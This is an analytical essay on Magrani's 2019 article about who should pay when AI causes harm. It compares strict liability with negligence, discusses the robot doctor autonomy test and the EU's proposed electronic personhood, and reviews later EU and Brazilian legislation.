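Magrani's *New perspectives on ethics and the laws of artificial intelligence* (2019) addresses the question his thesis left open, which is who should pay when an AI system causes harm. He argues that manufacturers should pay for now. He also argues that robots should not yet have their own legal status, but that lawmakers should keep the possibility open.

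The journal Internet Policy Review received the article in September 2018, five months after Magrani defended his thesis, and published it a year later. Some of it is older material. Magrani still calls the text "this thesis" in a footnote on insurance, and parts of the discussion of autonomy come from a chapter with almost the same title in Portuguese. He wrote the chapter with Rafael Viola and Priscilla Silva for a 2019 book on AI and law that Mulholland, his thesis supervisor, edited with Ana Frazão.

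### Distributed irresponsibility

Magrani begins with the claim from his thesis that no technology is morally neutral. He now supports it with the idea of a technical artifact, a man-made object with a function and a plan for its use. Makers choose both with their own aims in mind, so he concludes that the object itself has a moral character. This goes too far if it means that an object can deserve blame. A badly designed lock reflects its maker's carelessness, and the blame belongs to the maker.

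Magrani calls objects such as chairs and glasses "domesticated" because people have lived with them long enough to know their risks. Learning systems are different because they change their behaviour as they take in data, and even their programmers may be unable to explain a result. His main example is again Tay, Microsoft's abusive chatbot. Microsoft blamed users who exploited a vulnerability. Magrani sides with Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, who replied in a 2017 paper that the company still had to consider what might go wrong and should have watched the bot closely in its first 24 hours. He also agrees with them that developers should test unpredictable programs in a controlled environment and warn users about the remaining risks.

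Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay is a good argument for precautions but a poor example of a gap in liability. Although nobody could have predicted its exact posts, Microsoft could have foreseen that strangers would teach it abuse, and everyone knew the bot was Microsoft's.

The harder cases involve many people and devices at once. Magrani contrasts an aeroplane, a technical artifact, with aviation as a whole, a sociotechnical system. After a crash, investigators have to work out what each part of the system controlled and influenced, and the parts may have interacted in complicated ways.

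AI can make compensation harder to win, because a victim normally has to show a causal link between someone's conduct and the harm. It may be hard to prove that a learning system was defective, and harder still to prove that the defect existed when the manufacturer produced it. If no link is clear, nobody may have to pay. Magrani's own term for this is "distributed irresponsibility", though he acknowledges in a footnote that others call it the "problem of the many hands" or the "accountability gap".

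Some scholars would let courts presume that the group of companies behind a product caused the harm, which would make the victim's case easier to prove. Magrani accepts that this would settle many cases, but thinks it could be unfair when the harm results from the combined actions of people, institutions and machines.

Souza (2020), a civil law professor in Rio, denies in *Dilemas atuais do conceito jurídico de personalidade* that autonomous machines create a real gap in liability. He argues that however independent a machine becomes, someone designed, made, sold or profited from it, and the law can hold that person liable. If nobody pays, he argues, that is a political choice. He compares the difficulty to development risk, the older question of who should bear the harm from a product if nobody could have known about the danger when the manufacturer made it.

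Souza's argument is stronger. Uncertainty about the cause is a reason to change the rule on who pays, and legislators can do that without knowing what went wrong inside each system. Magrani's concern about fairness still matters when they choose the rule, because making everyone in the chain fully liable could ruin a small supplier who had little influence.

### Strict liability and negligence

Magrani surveys several existing rules that could apply to AI. Parents are responsible for their children and owners for their animals, so users who "trained" a system might be responsible for it too. He also reproduces a 2017 UNESCO scheme that makes the producer responsible for a robot that follows fixed rules. If the robot makes its own choices within a general policy, the designer, manufacturer, seller and user may all be responsible. He finds the scheme useful but too simple to divide responsibility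 fairly.

More importantly, he compares strict liability, under which whoever causes harm pays even if they took proper care, with negligence, under which they pay only if they failed to take it.

A hypothetical example, not taken from Magrani, shows the difference. Suppose an AI system will cause expected harm of 100 if its developer takes no special care. Extra testing costs 30 and cuts the expected harm to 40. Courts treat the testing as proper care because it costs less than the 60 in harm it prevents.

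| Rule | Developer's cost without testing | Developer's cost with testing | Harm left to victims after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Negligence | 100 | 30 | 40 |

The developer tests under either rule, because both 70 and 30 are less than 100. The remaining 40 falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence. Magrani makes the same points in general terms. Strict liability still gives developers a reason to be careful, and negligence gives potential victims more reason to protect themselves. That second effect is worth little when victims cannot protect themselves, as with a patient who cannot check the software that reads a scan.

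The liability rule can also determine whether a product reaches the market. If the developer in the example expects to earn 50 before these costs, it makes a profit of 20 under negligence and a loss of 20 under strict liability. Such a loss could produce the "chilling effects" on innovation that Magrani wants to avoid. But testing and harm together cost 70, more than the product earns, so negligence keeps it on the market by leaving part of the cost with the victims. Souza is sceptical of the innovation argument because industry kept growing when strict liability expanded greatly in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

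Negligence is also hard to apply to AI because a court must first decide what proper care would have been. Magrani notes that courts had not clearly defined the duties of people who create AI. He cites George Cole, who argued in 1990 that negligence would suit the field best as it developed, but adds that the rule is difficult to apply when errors are unpredictable or unavoidable. He does not choose between the two rules in general. As an interim answer, he proposes consumer law, which in Brazil imposes strict liability for defective products.

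### The robot doctor

Magrani then asks whether the answer should change as machines become more autonomous. He takes a test from Karni Chagal-Feferkorn's *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019), which uses four stages of decision-making that the military strategist John Boyd described:

1. **Observe:** collect current information from the available sources.
2. **Orient:** analyse the information and update the picture of the situation.
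3. **Decide:** choose a course of action.
4. **Act:** carry out the decision.

The more stages a system handles by itself, the less its manufacturer can predict what it will do. Chagal-Feferkorn, an Israeli lawyer, compares a Roomba vacuum cleaner, an autopilot, a self-driving car and a robot doctor. She also asks whether each one chooses its own sources of information, replaces professionals in complex fields, and makes life-and-death decisions. The robot doctor meets most of her criteria.

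Magrani describes a robot doctor that could replace people in diagnosis and surgery. It might observe by collecting symptoms and scans, orient by comparing them with the patient's medical history, decide on an operation, and act by performing it. He focuses on how much weight the machine gives the medical history. The more independently it makes such decisions, he argues, the more remote human responsibility becomes. He would also consider how many factors the algorithm weighed and how far its decision determined the harm.

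The manufacturer could instead program the machine to consult a human whenever its certainty fell below a set level. Magrani thinks this would increase the manufacturer's responsibility. His reasoning is understandable, since the manufacturer would choose the level, but it has the perverse result that a company that added a safety check would take on more liability than one that let the machine operate alone. Souza similarly warns that if developers expect less liability as their machines become more autonomous, they have less reason to spend time and money on preventing harm.

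The test also doesn't fully support the conclusion Magrani draws from it. He writes that the closer machines get to the robot doctor, the more reasonable new forms of liability, rights or even legal personhood become. But Chagal-Feferkorn is asking when products liability should apply to algorithms, and she discusses the four stages as part of one reason for products liability, which is promoting safety. In the first part of her paper, she even asks why the law should not use autonomy to separate products from "thinking algorithms". A system that handles all four stages may fit ordinary product rules badly, but that does not make it a good candidate for personhood.

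Negri (2020), in *Robôs como pessoas*, adds that people often confuse autonomy with unpredictability. A machine under direct human control can also behave unexpectedly, and people can foresee some risks even when they cannot foresee everything. The manufacturer of a robot doctor could not predict each wrong diagnosis, but it would know that there will be some and could buy insurance on that basis.

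### Insurance, compensation funds and electronic personhood

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. Under that status, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long term become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Parliament also said that, at least for the time being, a human, not a robot, must be responsible.

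The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Consumers or companies could buy the insurance, much as they do for cars. A fund could cover all autonomous robots or just one category, financed by a fee when a robot goes on the market or by regular payments over its lifetime. Magrani leaves the details open, including who should pay.

He calls the European proposal a practical response to distributed irresponsibility, because victims could claim on the insurance or the fund even when they could not show who caused the harm. He also considers how the law might punish a robot, and suggests reprogramming it or making it compensate the victim. But a robot can pay only if someone has given it money or insured it, so victims would still depend on the insurance or the fund. The proposal would also not have covered his main example, Tay, which had no physical body. According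 to Negri, the Parliament's definition of an intelligent robot requires one.

Magrani's conclusions are more cautious than his praise for the proposal suggests:

- For the time being, manufacturers should answer for harm under consumer law.
- Sharing liability among the agents involved "seems a reasonable perspective", with each one's share depending on its control and influence over the situation and over the others.
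- Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, together with electronic personhood, could be an important step towards compensating victims.
- The reasons for electronic personhood "are not there yet", but lawmakers should not rule it out for the future if AI becomes autonomous enough.

In a footnote, he goes further and suggests that lawmakers could grant AI systems "subjectivity", a status with at least some rights, as a medium-term measure, because an AI "expresses a centre of interests". He does not explain what those interests are. He writes that this status would help guarantee compensation, but does not explain how giving a machine rights would help compensate victims.

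More than 150 experts from 14 countries had already signed an open letter against the Parliament's proposal. They argued that current robots have no moral standing and should not be considered capable of having rights. Magrani answers that machine intelligence may grow exponentially, so lawmakers should think about the question early. That is a fair reply to an objection about current robots, but it is a forecast and gives no reason to grant robots personhood.

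He also points out that the legal concept of a person has changed over time and once excluded enslaved people. Souza rejects comparisons between robots and human beings because he considers them a threat to human dignity. In his view, the law gives companies personality because it is useful to the people behind them, not because companies resemble people, and any proposal to give robots personality should pass the same test.

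Ugo Pagallo, whom Magrani quotes at length, takes a clearer position. He wants policymakers to consider new forms of liability, including some kind of legal agency for AI in contracts and business, but he rejects full legal personhood for the foreseeable future.

Several Brazilian civil lawyers think personhood is the wrong answer to a liability problem. They are criticising the European proposal, not Magrani's article, but most of their objections apply to both. Souza points out that legal personality usually limits liability, since a company's debts are normally paid only from its own assets. A robot would need enough money to cover damage of unknown size, and requiring this would keep small developers out of the market. If the law let the robot hold less money, victims would be better off suing whoever put it into operation. Courts would then need a way to look past the robot to its makers,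 as they already do with abusive companies, and would have to deal with all the disputes this causes.

Negri worries that legal personhood for robots would hide the people who are responsible. He compares personhood with limited liability in business. A bank can negotiate with a company over the risk that the company will not pay, but people harmed by a mining disaster never had that chance, and neither would a pedestrian hit by a robot. He also observes that the law can set money aside in a fund without creating a new legal person to own it.

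Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva (2020), in *Pessoa e sujeito de direito*, come closest to Magrani's view. They reject the argument that machines cannot be legal persons because they have no soul or feelings, since companies have neither. But they conclude that compulsory insurance could protect victims without creating a new kind of legal person, and that Brazilian law should treat AI as a thing for now. Like Magrani, they would not dismiss the European idea entirely.

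Magrani himself warns of the main danger, that personhood could become "a convenient tool for companies" that want to escape responsibility to users and consumers. As safeguards, he proposes continued ethical debate, good data governance and a list of values such as fairness, security and accountability. He also returns to the idea of law as meta-technology and asks for safety and privacy by design. These measures might prevent some harm, but none of them determines who pays for the rest. It would be safer to keep manufacturers liable whatever status the robot has, and to treat its insurance as an extra source of compensation. Souza also considers this version and notes that the robot would then be only an additional guarantor.

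Greater autonomy mainly changes which people should pay. A surgeon who uses ordinary instruments controls the operation. If a robot doctor operates alone, it makes less sense to hold a surgeon responsible and more sense to look to the manufacturer that trained the machine and the hospital that chose to use it. Magrani's own principle of control and influence leads to this result. A compensation fund could cover cases where the manufacturer has gone bankrupt and nobody else is in control, in which personhood might seem more useful. Souza accepts that a machine might one day become so autonomous that its actions break the causal link with its makers, but he sees no reason to make it a person even then.

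Based on the technology of 2019, Magrani thought that substantial or full robotic autonomy was not close. AI systems have since become much better at acting alone. The condition he set for reconsidering personhood is therefore closer to being met, but the argument that autonomy justifies personhood is no stronger than it was.

### The law since 2019

The European Union has not created electronic persons, and the European Parliament has moved away from the idea. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

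The EU has updated its product liability rules instead. Directive 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not negligent. It also addresses much of Magrani's concern about proof. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply until then. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

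Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, has passed the Senate but has been held up in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. By July the Chamber had put off the vote until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October deputies were still discussing the bill and the 37 others attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).
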